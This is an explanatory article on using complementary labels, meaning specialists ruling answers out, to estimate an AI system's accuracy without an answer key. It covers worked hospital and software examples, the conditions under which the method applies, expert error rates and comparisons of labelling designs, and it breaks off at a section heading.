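# Complementary labels: evaluating AI outputs with experts who can only rule answers out

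## What a complementary label is and why it helps when nobody holds the answer key

A complementary label marks one answer to a question as wrong without identifying the right one. A cardiologist who cannot name the disease in a puzzling case may still be sure that it is not heart disease, and "not cardiac" is then a complementary label for that case. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposed collecting such labels from specialists who each know one narrow field, and using them to estimate how often an AI system is right on questions that none of the specialists could answer alone.

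Suppose a hospital wants to check an AI system that reads difficult cases and names the specialty each disease belongs to. There are 1,000 cases, each with four *options* (cardiology, oncology, neurology and infectious disease), of which exactly one is right. The technical papers write K for the number of options, so here K = 4. The hospital has no *answer key*, meaning a record of the right option for every case, but it does have a *specialist* in each of the four fields.

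For every case, the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random, each with an equal chance (*random routing*), and asks whether the case belongs to their field. A yes is a *confirmation* and gives the case a *true label*, which identifies the right option and which technical papers call an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, that is a *rejection*, or complementary label. Because one option in four is right and the specialist is picked without regard to the case, about a quarter of the answers should be yes, even if most of the patients have cancer. This example therefore uses 250 confirmations and 750 rejections.

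The AI system names the right specialty on 205 of the 250 confirmed cases. On 50 of the 750 rejected cases, it gives the answer the specialist ruled out, which counts as a *hit*. Nobody knows whether it was right on the other 700, but the number of hits still helps us estimate its accuracy. A system that was always right would produce no hits, and one that picked at random among the four specialties would produce about 188, a quarter of 750. Fifty is much closer to zero, and a one-line correction converts it into an estimated accuracy of 80 percent.

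*Accuracy*, written A, is the share of questions on which the system picks the right option. Without an answer key, the hospital can only estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong because of bias or chance. An *unbiased estimator* is a formula whose average, over many repetitions of the whole exercise with fresh cases and fresh draws of specialists, equals the quantity sought. Counting the 700 avoided rejections as successes would give 93 percent (the *avoidance rate*, q), which is a biased estimate of accuracy. It overstates accuracy however many cases the hospital adds, because a system can avoid the ruled-out option and still choose another wrong one. The error due to chance is measured by the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples, which shrinks as cases accumulate. On the confirmed cases alone, the system scores 205 out of 250,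 or 82 percent, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

A complementary label is weaker evidence than a true label unless there are only two options. In that case, as Ishida, Niu and colleagues pointed out in *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017), ruling out one option identifies the other as correct. With four options, a rejection leaves three candidates, and with sixteen it leaves fifteen. If true labels were available at the same price, there would be no reason to choose complementary ones.

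### Why answer keys run out

Often, though, nobody can supply true labels. Standard methods of training an AI system depend on somebody being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. In supervised fine-tuning, the system learns to imitate example answers supplied by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the system's outputs, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with an automatic check, but somebody has to be able to write that check. Yin and colleagues argue that all of these methods falter on questions too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any one person to verify. Testing has the same weakness, because evaluators usually score a system by comparing its answers with a key.

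Their explanation is specialisation. As problems get harder, experts narrow their fields. Medicine has cardiologists and oncologists, finance has analysts who follow a single industry, and science has sub-subfields. A hard problem can span several of these fields. As general support, they cite a 2007 paper by Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi on the growing dominance of teams in producing knowledge. That paper reasonably supports the idea that knowledge is divided, but it doesn't show that no individual could check a given answer. Anyone using the method would have to establish that for their own task.

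Reviewers can be short of time as well as expertise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says human supervision does not scale because an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark with too much material for people to label. They supplied the reference labels for 15 of 54 directories, and a language model tuned to match human scores supplied the other 39, because the alternative was to have no benchmark. More reviewers would have fixed that shortage, but adding reviewers doesn't help when they all lack the same expertise, as when a hospital hires more cardiologists but needs someone who also knows oncology.

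The wider research problem of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check is called *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions from the literature. Amodei and colleagues (2016) stressed making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) surveys several families of proposals. Some set up an adversarial exchange, such as a debate between AI systems with a person as judge. Others break a hard evaluation into simpler pieces that people can supervise and then recombine, or have an AI system give feedback based on written principles. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using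 such protocols in production, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether they work on research tasks that lack clear criteria for success.

Complementary labels are a modest method in this field. They require questions with a fixed list of options, and they primarily provide a measurement. They also differ from proposals that break a task into pieces. In the hospital's test, the cardiologist sees the whole case, and so would the oncologist. The specialists' existing training divides the work, which is why Yin and colleagues think the approach can work for tasks that are hard to break up. Their other example is software debugging, where nobody may know the cause of a fault, but the engineers in charge of each component may still be able to confirm that the fault is not in theirs.

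### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

People say that a question has no ground truth in at least three situations, which need different remedies. In the first, no single specialist knows the answer, but several could work it out together. In the second, there is an answer, but no group of people can determine it. In the third, there is no determinate answer. Complementary labels help only in the first situation.

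Suppose the hospital asks all four specialists about the same case. If each judges their own field correctly, one says yes and three say no, which identifies the answer. Even if the specialists are too cautious ever to say yes, the hospital can still find the answer by elimination, as long as they reject every wrong option and don't reject the right one. Logicians call this distributed knowledge: the members of a group could deduce a fact by pooling what they know, though none of them could deduce it alone.

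The hospital could get its answer key by showing each case to enough people. If it stopped at the first yes, or after three noes, it would need 2.25 questions per case on average, or about 2,250 for the whole set. Random routing needs only 1,000, but the hospital never learns the diagnosis in the 750 rejected cases. It can estimate how good the AI system is overall, but for most cases it can't tell whether the system's answer was right.

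Yin and colleagues write of "superhuman tasks", but these tasks are superhuman only in the sense that they exceed any one person. The protocol calls for one competent annotator per option, and a full set of competent annotators can solve the problem by elimination. If a task exceeded everyone's combined ability, the protocol would lack the annotators it needs.

Suppose a patient died years ago, leaving no autopsy, no stored samples and only a page of vague notes. The patient had a specific disease, but all four specialists may have to answer that they cannot tell. If only the cardiologist can rule anything out, and rules out the heart, then an AI system that says "cardiac" is certainly wrong, so a single rejection can still expose an error. But the hospital can no longer convert the share of hits into an accuracy, because the correction assumes that every wrong option was equally likely to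 be ruled out, and here only the cardiac option could be.

Most published work on questions without known answers addresses a slightly different situation. *UQ* (2025) assesses language models on unsolved questions and instructs the judge to reject any answer that merely remarks that the problem is open, but somebody may solve such a question next year. For tasks beyond human capability, researchers have tried training a model on easier questions, in the hope that its truthfulness carries over to hard ones, or training it with no outside labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test data made such techniques look better than they are, partly because it included only items to which the model could give a well-defined answer. They built harder data sets and found no technique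 that did reliably well on any of their challenges. Complementary labels don't help with tasks beyond human capability, because they come from people who know enough to rule answers out.

Sometimes nobody holds the answer key because the question has no determinate answer. Psychologists sort troubled thoughts into types of cognitive distortion, such as catastrophising, but these types can overlap. For *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts reviewed 101 texts on which a language model's labels disagreed with the existing reference labels. The experts did not know which label came from which source, and each expert's choices split almost evenly between the two. The study concluded that this comparison could neither prove nor disprove the validity of either set of labels.

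An even split may mean that the cases were hard or that the two sets of labels were wrong equally often, so it doesn't prove that the texts have no right label. But if a text does fit two categories equally well, it violates the premise that exactly one option is right, and the share of questions on which the system picks the right option no longer has a clear value to estimate. Yin and colleagues accept this limit, writing that once the boundary of the truth itself becomes ambiguous, neither kind of label is reliably defined and a new measure of accuracy would be needed.

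### From cheaper training data to evaluation

Ishida and colleagues introduced complementary labels in 2017 to save money when crowdworkers sort examples for training a classifier, a program that assigns each item to one of several classes. Picking the right class from a long list is slow. It is quicker to choose one class at random and ask the worker whether the item belongs to it. The hospital uses the same procedure, with specialists instead of crowdworkers.

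They proved that complementary labels alone allow an unbiased estimate of a classifier's expected loss, the average penalty for its mistakes, as long as the penalty has a certain symmetry. A classifier can therefore learn without seeing a true label, but it learns less from each example, and this disadvantage grows with the number of classes. On handwritten digits, their simple classifiers reached about 95 percent accuracy with three classes and under 60 percent with all ten, although telling ten digits apart is also harder.

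A year later, in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018), Ishida, Niu and colleagues removed the symmetry condition and noticed that the resulting formula could also be used to evaluate classifiers. People who train a classifier usually choose between versions of it by measuring errors on examples with true labels. The new formula let them choose using only complementary labels. One application the researchers had in mind was surveys on very private matters. A respondent's true answer could be converted into a complementary label before anyone stored it, so even a small set of true labels might be impossible to get.

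Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019) later loosened the assumptions further in *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* by allowing several ruled-out classes per example, which would suit a doctor who can exclude two specialties at once. Saving effort remained the usual motive. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) still recommend complementary labels as easier and cheaper to collect than true ones, but warn that real annotators may not spread their rejections evenly over the wrong classes.

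Yin and colleagues submitted the first version of their paper on 26 October 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Two of the three researchers had worked on complementary labels since the 2017 paper, and the mathematics comes mostly from earlier work. Their accuracy formula is the 2018 result applied to plain right-or-wrong scoring. The new part is the reason for using it. A crowdworker who rejects a class could usually have found the right one with more time, whereas ruling out an answer is the most the cardiologist can do. In their experiments, however, Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels from benchmarks with known answers instead of asking experts to rule answers out, because collecting genuinely superhuman tasks would have cost too much.

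## Deciding whether a task suits the method

Someone with a real task has to draw up a list of possible answers and find people who can judge them, whereas a benchmark with known answers comes with a fixed list and the right answer marked. Even a suitable benchmark can be hard to find. Yin and colleagues knew of no public medical benchmark in which each class corresponds to a medical specialty, so they used abstracts of medical papers, sorted by type of disease, as a stand-in.

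A task suits the method if it meets four conditions:

- The list of options is closed and contains the right answer.
- Exactly one option is right.
- Every option has a specialist.
- Each specialist can judge their own option without solving the whole problem.

The hospital's test seems to meet all four, but small changes to it would break any of them.

### When the list or the panel is wrong

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are hormonal disorders, which belong to endocrinology, and endocrinology isn't on the list. All four specialists would correctly say no to these cases. The AI system has to choose from the same list, so it gets all 100 wrong. If it is right on 80 percent of the other 900, its true accuracy is 72 percent.

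The confirmed cases would hide this, because nobody can confirm a hormonal disorder and so none of the 100 would be among them. On average the hospital would get 225 confirmations and the system would match 180 of them, so its accuracy would appear to be 80 percent. The rejections give a more accurate estimate in this example. The system's answer would be the option ruled out in about 70 of 775 rejections, which the usual correction converts into an accuracy of 73 percent. That is still slightly too high, because a wrong answer to a hormonal case has only one chance in four of being the option ruled out, while the correction assumes one chance in three.

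The hospital could make the list complete by adding "none of these", but only someone able to rule out all four specialties could confirm that option. A case report, *Delayed Diagnosis of a Large Parietal Meningioma Presenting as Progressive Proprioceptive Loss*, describes a patient with a brain tumour whose podiatrist, chiropractor and optometrist each looked for a cause within their own field. It concludes that an earlier referral to neurology would probably have led to a diagnosis weeks or months sooner. A panel of those three could have correctly rejected every option without anyone suggesting a tumour.

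A different problem arises when a case has two right options. An infection of a heart valve could reasonably count as cardiology or as infectious disease, and both specialists might say yes to it. If the system answers "infectious disease" and the hospital happens to ask the cardiologist, who says yes, the system's defensible answer is marked wrong. A system that always chose one of the two right options would score only about 50 percent on the confirmed cases of this kind. On the rejected cases, a wrong answer would count too heavily, because with only two wrong options it has a one in two chance of being the option ruled out, and the correction counts each mistake as one and a half.

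Even carefully written exams contain questions with more than one defensible answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written mostly by academics, and dropped several for this reason. One question about fatigue life required an assumption about the maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer was based on ten million, but one million is equally standard.

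A written rule can remove some overlaps. For example, the hospital might decide that a case belongs to whichever specialty would lead the treatment, and tell every specialist this before the test begins. The rule only helps if specialists can apply it using knowledge of their own fields. It wouldn't help a cardiologist who had to judge how serious a patient's infection was before she could say whether cardiology would lead.

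If the hospital has no neurologist and asks only the other three specialists, nobody will ever rule out neurology. A system that answered "neurology" to every case would then produce no hits, and the correction would give it an accuracy of 100 percent. It would also match none of the confirmed cases, which should make the hospital suspicious, but a system that answered "neurology" only somewhat too often would be harder to catch.

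### Why a reliable "no" implies a reliable "yes"

The cardiologist only has to say whether a case is heart disease. If she rejects every case of another disease and never rejects a case of heart disease, then any case she doesn't reject must be heart disease. Both answers come from the same judgement, so she can confirm heart disease as reliably as she can rule it out. Her no is weaker evidence than her yes only because it leaves the other three options open.

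Yin and colleagues write that specialists' judgements "may fail to positively certify correctness" but readily show that certain options are wrong. That fits a cautious doctor, who says no when she is sure and "I can't exclude it" when she isn't. Her noes may all be correct, but the method requires her to rule out every wrong option, and she doesn't. She probably hesitates over the cases that most resemble heart disease, and those may well be the ones the AI system gets wrong.

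In the running example, suppose the specialists firmly reject 600 of the 750 cases outside their fields and hesitate over the other 150. If 30 of the 50 hits were among those 150, the hospital would see only 20 hits in 600 rejections, and the estimate would rise from 80 to 90 percent. Counting hesitation as a yes would be no better, because 150 of the resulting 400 confirmations would be false.

A specialist must be able to tell their own option from everything else on the list, including the things that look like it. Some questions make that impossible. Nobody specialises in a single option of a multiple-choice mathematics problem, for example, and the only way to judge an option is to solve the problem. Questions that ask for the best available answer are also unsuitable, because a specialist who knows about only one option can't say whether it is the most plausible. Phan, Gatti and colleagues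 (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, explain that researchers sometimes used the multiple-choice format to ask for the most plausible of the options given, and that reviewers had to weigh the choices against each other.

### Options that depend on two fields

A hospital might ask an AI system to choose among four treatment plans for patients who have both cancer and a weak heart. Exactly one plan works against the tumour and is safe for the heart. Of the others, one works but would harm the heart, one is safe but doesn't work, and one neither works nor is safe.

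The oncologist can rule out the two plans that don't work, but she can't tell the right plan from the effective one that would harm the heart, because she doesn't know what the patient's heart would tolerate. The cardiologist can rule out plans that would harm the heart but doesn't know which of the others would work. The correction gives the wrong result here because the experts can only rule answers out.

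If the hospital picks a plan at random and then asks one of the two doctors at random, half of the rejections will be of the plan that fails on both counts, because either doctor can reject it. The other two wrong plans will each account for a quarter, but the correction assumes that all three wrong plans account for a third each. A system that chose the effective but dangerous plan for every patient would get an estimated accuracy of 25 percent, when the true figure is zero. Neither doctor can confirm that a plan is right, so there would be no confirmations to compare this estimate with.

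The hospital could have the two doctors judge each plan together. As a pair they can reliably say yes or no, so they count as one specialist in the method, at twice the cost. But if each plan depended on all four fields, every question would need the whole panel, and a panel that can judge one plan completely could usually work out which plan is right. It may be better to split the question. The oncologist can directly answer "Does this drug work on this tumour?", so that question doesn't need complementary labels.

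### What specialists can judge in practice

The method assumes that expertise is narrow and that specialists are reliable within their own field. Results on GPQA, a set of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, provide evidence on both assumptions. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, even though they spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web.

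Expertise in one science therefore helped very little in another, which supports dividing up the work. But the experts were wrong on a quarter to a third of the questions in their own field. Their task also differed from that of the hospital's specialists, because they chose among four options instead of judging one.

An expert's accuracy at picking the right option gives a rough estimate of their error rates on yes-or-no questions, assuming that they see one option at random, say yes only if they would have picked it, and spread their wrong picks evenly. Experts who are 65 percent accurate would reject the right option 35 percent of the time (the *false rejection rate*, r) and confirm a wrong one about 12 percent of the time (the *false confirmation rate*, s). About 88 percent of their noes would be correct, compared with 65 percent of their yeses.

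The 88 percent makes the experts look much better at ruling answers out than at confirming them, mostly because three options in four are wrong. A person who said no to everything without reading the questions would be correct 75 percent of the time, and the skilled outsiders would reach 78 percent. Anyone choosing specialists should measure r and s separately, because a high share of correct "no" answers is very weak evidence of expertise.

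Audits of Humanity's Last Exam also shed light on how well one expert can certify an answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to the exam, and the organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of auditing, each on 300 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the official answers. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, missed by the others, that confirmed an answer.

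Outside auditors have been harsher. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse researchers used an AI agent and independent experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted around 30 percent of the official answers and supported around 50 percent, while the rest depended on interpretation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports 16 wrong or unphysical answers among 99 physics questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions and could verify only 668 as they stood. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, although some of the revised questions had faults only in the explanation.

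These figures probably overstate how often experts are wrong in general, because the organisers kept questions that leading AI systems failed to answer, and questions with wrong official answers are likely to be among them. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat one specialist's word as final, particularly in medicine and biology.

Doctors may also favour diagnoses from their own field. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, asked 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine to talk through four patient cases each, and analysed their reasoning. The physicians came up with more possible diagnoses inside their own specialty than outside it, and considered those diagnoses more probable. The researchers concluded that specialists try to "pull" cases towards their specialty. In the hospital's test, that habit would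 produce false confirmations. The study was small and asked for diagnoses instead of a yes or no about one field, so the hospital can't use it to estimate how many to expect. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* (Scott and Campbell, 2018), a commentary, similarly suggests that specialists are more prone than generalists to anchoring, or holding on to a first impression.

In *A qualitative approach to identify barriers to multi-professional teamwork among medical professors*, an interview study at Iranian teaching hospitals, one participant said that specialists believe a disease belongs to them, while another said that specialists who are asked about a different part of the body claim that it isn't their specialty. These are only anecdotes, but the second points to an ambiguity. "Not my specialty" is a complementary label if the doctor has examined the evidence and ruled out heart disease,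 but not if the doctor would simply rather not judge the case.

Asking about one named option may prevent some mistakes. *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt* cites earlier research by Graber and colleagues, who found that specialists who miss a serious condition rarely lack detailed knowledge of it. More often they don't think of it, or something misleads them. A direct question about heart disease makes the cardiologist consider it, though she may still misjudge it if the evidence is misleading.

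Knowing about look-alike diseases seems to help experts reject wrong diagnoses reliably. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* reports a study in which 62 internal medicine residents worked through some cases and then diagnosed new ones, four of which resembled the earlier cases but had different causes. Residents who knew more about the features that separate similar diseases repeated the earlier diagnosis in 0.35 of the four cases on average, compared with 0.97 for those who knew less. To reject cases reliably, a cardiologist therefore needs to know something about the conditions that imitate heart disease, even if she couldn't diagnose them herself.

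Specialists in the same field also differ from each other. Stanford FSI's *Missed diagnoses* describes a study by Chan and Gentzkow of 4.67 million chest X-rays from emergency rooms for American veterans. The hospitals assigned radiologists to cases at random, and the researchers studied how often each radiologist diagnosed one condition, pneumonia. That is close to the procedure in the running example. The radiologists diagnosed pneumonia at very different rates, and skill accounted for 39 percent of the variation. If a hospital appoints one cardiologist to judge every cardiac option, the results therefore depend partly on that person's skill.

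### Turning an open-ended task into options

Many questions people want to ask an AI system have no list of options. For example, if an online shop asks why some of its customers' payments fail, the system can give any explanation. In Yin and colleagues' debugging example, the software's components serve as the list of options.

The shop might begin with four components, each with its own team: the website, the payment service, the order database and the internal network. The bank that processes the payments may also be at fault, which makes five options. The shop can't question the bank's engineers, so it needs an employee who can test the connection to the bank and judge that option.

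Next, the shop has to define what it means for the fault to be "in" a component. Suppose the payment service sends dates in one format and the database expects another. Each team can show that its own component meets its specification, so both say no, and no right answer is left on the list. If the shop instead counts any component that contributed to the failure, both teams may say yes. An extra option for "the link between payments and the database" would need both teams to judge it, like the treatment plan that needed two doctors. A simpler solution is to make the component that sends the data responsible for its format. The fault then lies in the payment service, and the database team can correctly rule out its own component.

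Each team also needs a way to check its own part. The payment engineers could replay a failed payment with every other component replaced by a stand-in known to behave correctly. If the payment still fails, the fault is theirs. If it goes through, they can rule out their component without knowing where the fault is. A team that says no only because nobody has complained about its component hasn't checked it, and has an obvious reason to prefer that answer.

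Finally, the AI system's reply has to match one of the five options. The shop can make the system choose from the list, or have somebody classify its explanation before any team has answered. Someone who already knows which option a team rejected can easily interpret a vague reply in whichever way suits them.

After the conversion, the shop measures only how often the system finds the right component. A system that names the payment service for the wrong reason, or proposes a repair that makes things worse, gets the same credit as one that diagnoses the fault correctly. The shop could also divide each component into modules and ask which one is at fault, but a list of payment modules contains the right answer only if the fault is in the payment service. The shop could therefore safely ask this second question only about faults that a team has confirmed, which would be about one in five.

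Breaking a task into small choices doesn't always produce options that an expert can rule out. *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes a framework in which people without technical expertise guide an AI system through a tree of small decisions about a website they want. The resulting requirements documents showed a 54 percent improvement in alignment, meaning how well they fitted what the users intended. But those decisions express preferences, and a specialist can't rule out a feature by saying the user is wrong to want it.

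### Suitable tasks, and alternatives for the rest

| Task | Suitable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the specialty a disease belongs to | Yes | Each option has a specialist, and a written rule can settle most overlaps |
| Sorting companies by main industry | Yes | Analysts follow single industries, though companies active in several need a rule |
| Finding the component that caused a software fault | Yes, after conversion | Each team can test its own component |
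| Choosing a treatment plan that must suit both heart and tumour | No | Each plan needs two specialists |
| Solving multiple-choice mathematics problems | No | Judging one option means solving the problem |
| Picking the most plausible explanation | No | A specialist has to compare all the options |
| Writing a research report | No | There is no closed list of answers |

For mathematics problems and other exam questions, evaluators can use consistency checks, which look for disagreement between several AI models, between repeated answers from one model, or between the models and an existing answer key. Before comparing models on statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. The review found two wrong answers in one exam's key, while other flagged questions were hard or depended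 on an image.

Such checks need models that don't all make the same mistakes and a person who can settle the disputes. They produce a list of suspicious questions rather than an accuracy figure, because models that agree can all be wrong. Zhai and colleagues used repeated model answers as part of their review of Humanity's Last Exam. After the corrections, the models they tested scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions whose wording or official answer had been faulty. Since model answers helped identify the faults, some of that gain may come from the answer key moving closer to the answers models tend to give.

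Debate between AI models suits questions where a person has to weigh competing explanations or plans. The human judge must be able to recognise the better argument, but doesn't have to solve the problem. Each debate produces a verdict on one question. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which more persuasive debaters led deliberately handicapped judges to better decisions. Researchers are still studying where the approach fails, including Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

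A reviewer of a long report may get more help from an AI assistant that points out possible flaws, as Bridgers, Jain and colleagues propose. They also suggest combining separate human and AI judgements based on which is likely to be more reliable on each item. Both ideas depend on knowing when to trust the AI, which is hard to establish without some known answers.

Cheap but unreliable labels are mainly useful for training. Mallen and Belrose had small language models label yes-or-no questions and used the results to train a stronger model. They assumed that a cheap label cost a tenth as much as a good one. When the budget would cover up to 64 good labels, buying only cheap ones worked best. A mixture worked best at budgets of 256 to 512 good labels, and buying only good labels worked best from about 1,000 upwards. The approach needs labels that are right more often than chance and a model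 that already has much of the relevant knowledge. Training this way improves the model, but the researchers still needed questions with known answers to measure the improvement.

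## Collecting the labels: whom to ask and what to ask

Once the hospital has a complete list of options and a specialist for each, it can start collecting labels. Yin and colleagues propose random routing, which takes one question per case. The hospital picks one of the K specialists at random and asks, "Is it yours?" It records a yes as a true label and a no as a complementary label, noting which option the specialist ruled out. The AI system answers the same cases separately, and the hospital compares the system's answers with the labels at the end.

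In their 2018 account of the procedure, Ishida and colleagues give the chance of drawing each class as 1/(K − 1). This looks like a slip for 1/K, because the draw has to include the right option as well as the wrong ones. With four options, chances of one third each would add up to more than one.

### Why the draw has to be random

Suppose the right answer to a case is oncology. The hospital gets a yes only if it draws the oncologist, which happens one time in four. The other three times in four, it draws one of the other three specialists, each equally likely, and gets a no that rules out that specialist's field. With K options, the chance of a yes is 1/K, and if the answer is no, each wrong option has a 1/(K − 1) chance of being the one ruled out.

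The result is the same whichever option is right and however hard the case is. Yin and colleagues say it holds "by construction". Feng and colleagues proved a more general version in which the question can name several options at once.

The proof assumes that specialists answer correctly and that the draw does not depend on the content of the case. If a nurse sent each case to the specialist who seemed most relevant, the hospital would get more confirmations, but its rejections would come mostly from fields that resemble the right one.

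In the running example, the expected numbers are 250 confirmations and 750 rejections. The actual numbers will typically differ from these by about 14. To give the specialists equal work, the hospital can list each specialist's name 250 times, shuffle the list and assign the cases in that order. Each case still has the same chance of going to any of the four specialists.

The rejections may be spread unevenly over the four fields. If 700 of the patients have cancer and each of the other fields has 100 cases, the oncologist will reject about 75 cases and each of the other experts about 225. The method still works, because it only requires that the wrong options for a given case be equally likely to be rejected.

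Yin and colleagues also require the true labels and the complementary labels to come from the same mix of cases. Random routing meets this requirement too, because a cancer case and a neurology case are equally likely to get a true label. In the example with 700 cancer patients, the oncologist would provide about 175 of the 250 confirmations, or 70 percent, which matches the share of cancer patients among all cases.

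### Simulated labels

Algorithm 1, the pseudocode in Yin and colleagues' appendix, starts with questions whose right answers are already known, so it isn't a guide to questioning specialists. For each question, a program shuffles the options and records where the right one ended up. If the question belongs to the set with true labels, the program scores the AI system against the right answer. Otherwise, it draws one of the wrong options at random, uses it as the complementary label and checks whether the system chose it.

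This is a sensible way to test the mathematics, because the researchers can compare the estimate with the real accuracy. But a hospital without an answer key can't run it, since the program has to know the right option to draw a wrong one. The simulated labels also contain no mistakes or hesitations beyond those in the answer key. And the researchers decide how many labels of each kind to include, whereas with random routing the number of options largely determines the proportions.

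The same appendix briefly describes a version for questions without known answers. The program proposes a label, and an annotator checks whether it is correct. This amounts to random routing if the program draws from all K options.

### Three ways to spend 1,000 questions

The hospital could instead ask the specialist for whichever option the AI system chose. If the system says "cardiology", the question goes to the cardiologist, whose yes or no shows whether the system was right. Or the hospital could keep asking about each case until it knew the answer, which takes 2.25 questions per case on average.

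The table compares the three designs when there are four options and the system is right 80 percent of the time. The figures are calculated from the running example, not taken from a published experiment. They assume that specialists make no mistakes and that every question costs the same.

| Design | Cases covered | What the hospital learns | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random routing, using both kinds of answer | 1,000 | The right option in about 250 cases, and one wrong option in each of the others | About 1.9 points |
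| Asking about the system's own answer | 1,000 | Whether the system was right in each case | About 1.3 points |
| Asking until the answer is known | About 444 | The right option in each case | About 1.9 points |

Asking about the system's own answer is the most precise method. Random routing picks the specialist for that answer in only about 250 of the 1,000 cases. In about 50 others, a different specialist says yes, so the system was wrong. In the remaining 700, a specialist rules out an option that the system didn't choose, which gives little evidence about whether the system was right.

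For a more exact comparison, we can calculate the statistical information that each question provides about accuracy. A randomly routed question has four possible outcomes:

- A specialist confirms an option, and the system chose it: probability A/K.
- A specialist confirms an option, and the system chose another: probability (1 − A)/K.
- A specialist rejects the option that the system chose: probability (1 − A)/K.
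- A specialist rejects an option that the system didn't choose: probability (A + K − 2)/K.

When A changes, each of these probabilities changes at a rate of 1/K, either up or down. To find the information per question, we square that rate, divide it by the probability of each outcome and add up the four results:

(1/K) × [1/A + 2/(1 − A) + 1/(A + K − 2)]

For K = 4 and A = 0.8, this comes to about 2.9 per randomly routed question. A question about the system's own answer provides 1/[A(1 − A)], or 6.25. The standard error of the best estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so 1,000 randomly routed questions give a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. The hospital would need about 2,150 randomly routed questions to match the precision of 1,000 questions about the system's own answers.

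The gap widens as the list of options grows. With sixteen options and the same accuracy, 1,000 randomly routed questions would give a standard error of about 3.8 points. Asking about the system's own answer would still give 1.3 points, because each case needs one verdict regardless of the number of options.

Random routing is about as precise as asking until the answer is known. With four options, the two methods tie when the system is right 70 percent of the time. Random routing is slightly more precise above that level and slightly less precise below it.

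A hospital that wants to measure one system and also build an answer key can combine two of the designs. It would ask about the system's own answer first and go on to the other specialists only if the first specialist rules that answer out. That takes about 1.33 questions per case, so 1,000 questions would cover 750 cases and give a standard error of about 1.5 points. For a single system, this seems better than random routing unless the hospital has another reason to draw the specialists at random.

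### When random routing is worth it

One such reason is that the hospital wants to test several systems. Randomly routed labels don't depend on any system's answers, so the same 1,000 labels can be used for every system, including those not yet built. If the hospital asked about each system's own answers instead, it would have to divide its 1,000 questions among the systems. If every system were right 80 percent of the time, random routing would give a standard error of 1.9 points for each, however many there were. Asking about each system's own answers would give about 1.8 points with two systems, 2.2 with three and 4 with ten.

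This comparison is a little unfair to the direct questions, because one verdict can cover two systems that give the same answer. Old verdicts can also partly score a new system. Suppose the hospital has asked about the first system's answers and received 800 yeses and 200 noes. A second system gives the right answer in 640 of the 800 confirmed cases and repeats the first system's mistake in 80 of the other 200. Until the hospital asks about its answers in the remaining 120 cases, its score could be anywhere from 64 to 76 percent.

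A complete answer key for 444 cases can be reused just as well, and it also shows which of a system's answers were wrong. But random routing needs only one specialist per case, so the hospital can send out all 1,000 questions at once instead of waiting for the cardiologist's answer before deciding whether to ask the neurologist. If that delay doesn't matter, the answer key is probably more useful.

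Random routing also keeps specialists from guessing what the system said. If every question concerns the system's own answer, 80 percent of the correct responses will be yes, and a specialist may soon notice that yes is usually correct. With random routing, the question contains no information about the system's answer. The hospital could instead disguise direct questions by mixing in others about options the system didn't choose. About 700 of these would reduce the share of yeses to half. The total of 1,700 questions is still fewer than the 2,150 that random routing needs for the same precision, so secrecy alone isn't a strong reason to prefer random routing when there is only one system.

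Finally, the labels may already exist. A cardiologist's notes may say that a patient's symptoms don't come from the heart, or a software team may have closed a fault report because its component was working. Such records cost almost nothing, but the people who wrote them rarely received their cases at random. Doctors, for example, usually refer patients to the specialist who seems most likely to help. Before using old records, the hospital should find out how cases reached each specialist, because the simple correction is justified only if they were assigned effectively at random.

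### Asking about several options at once

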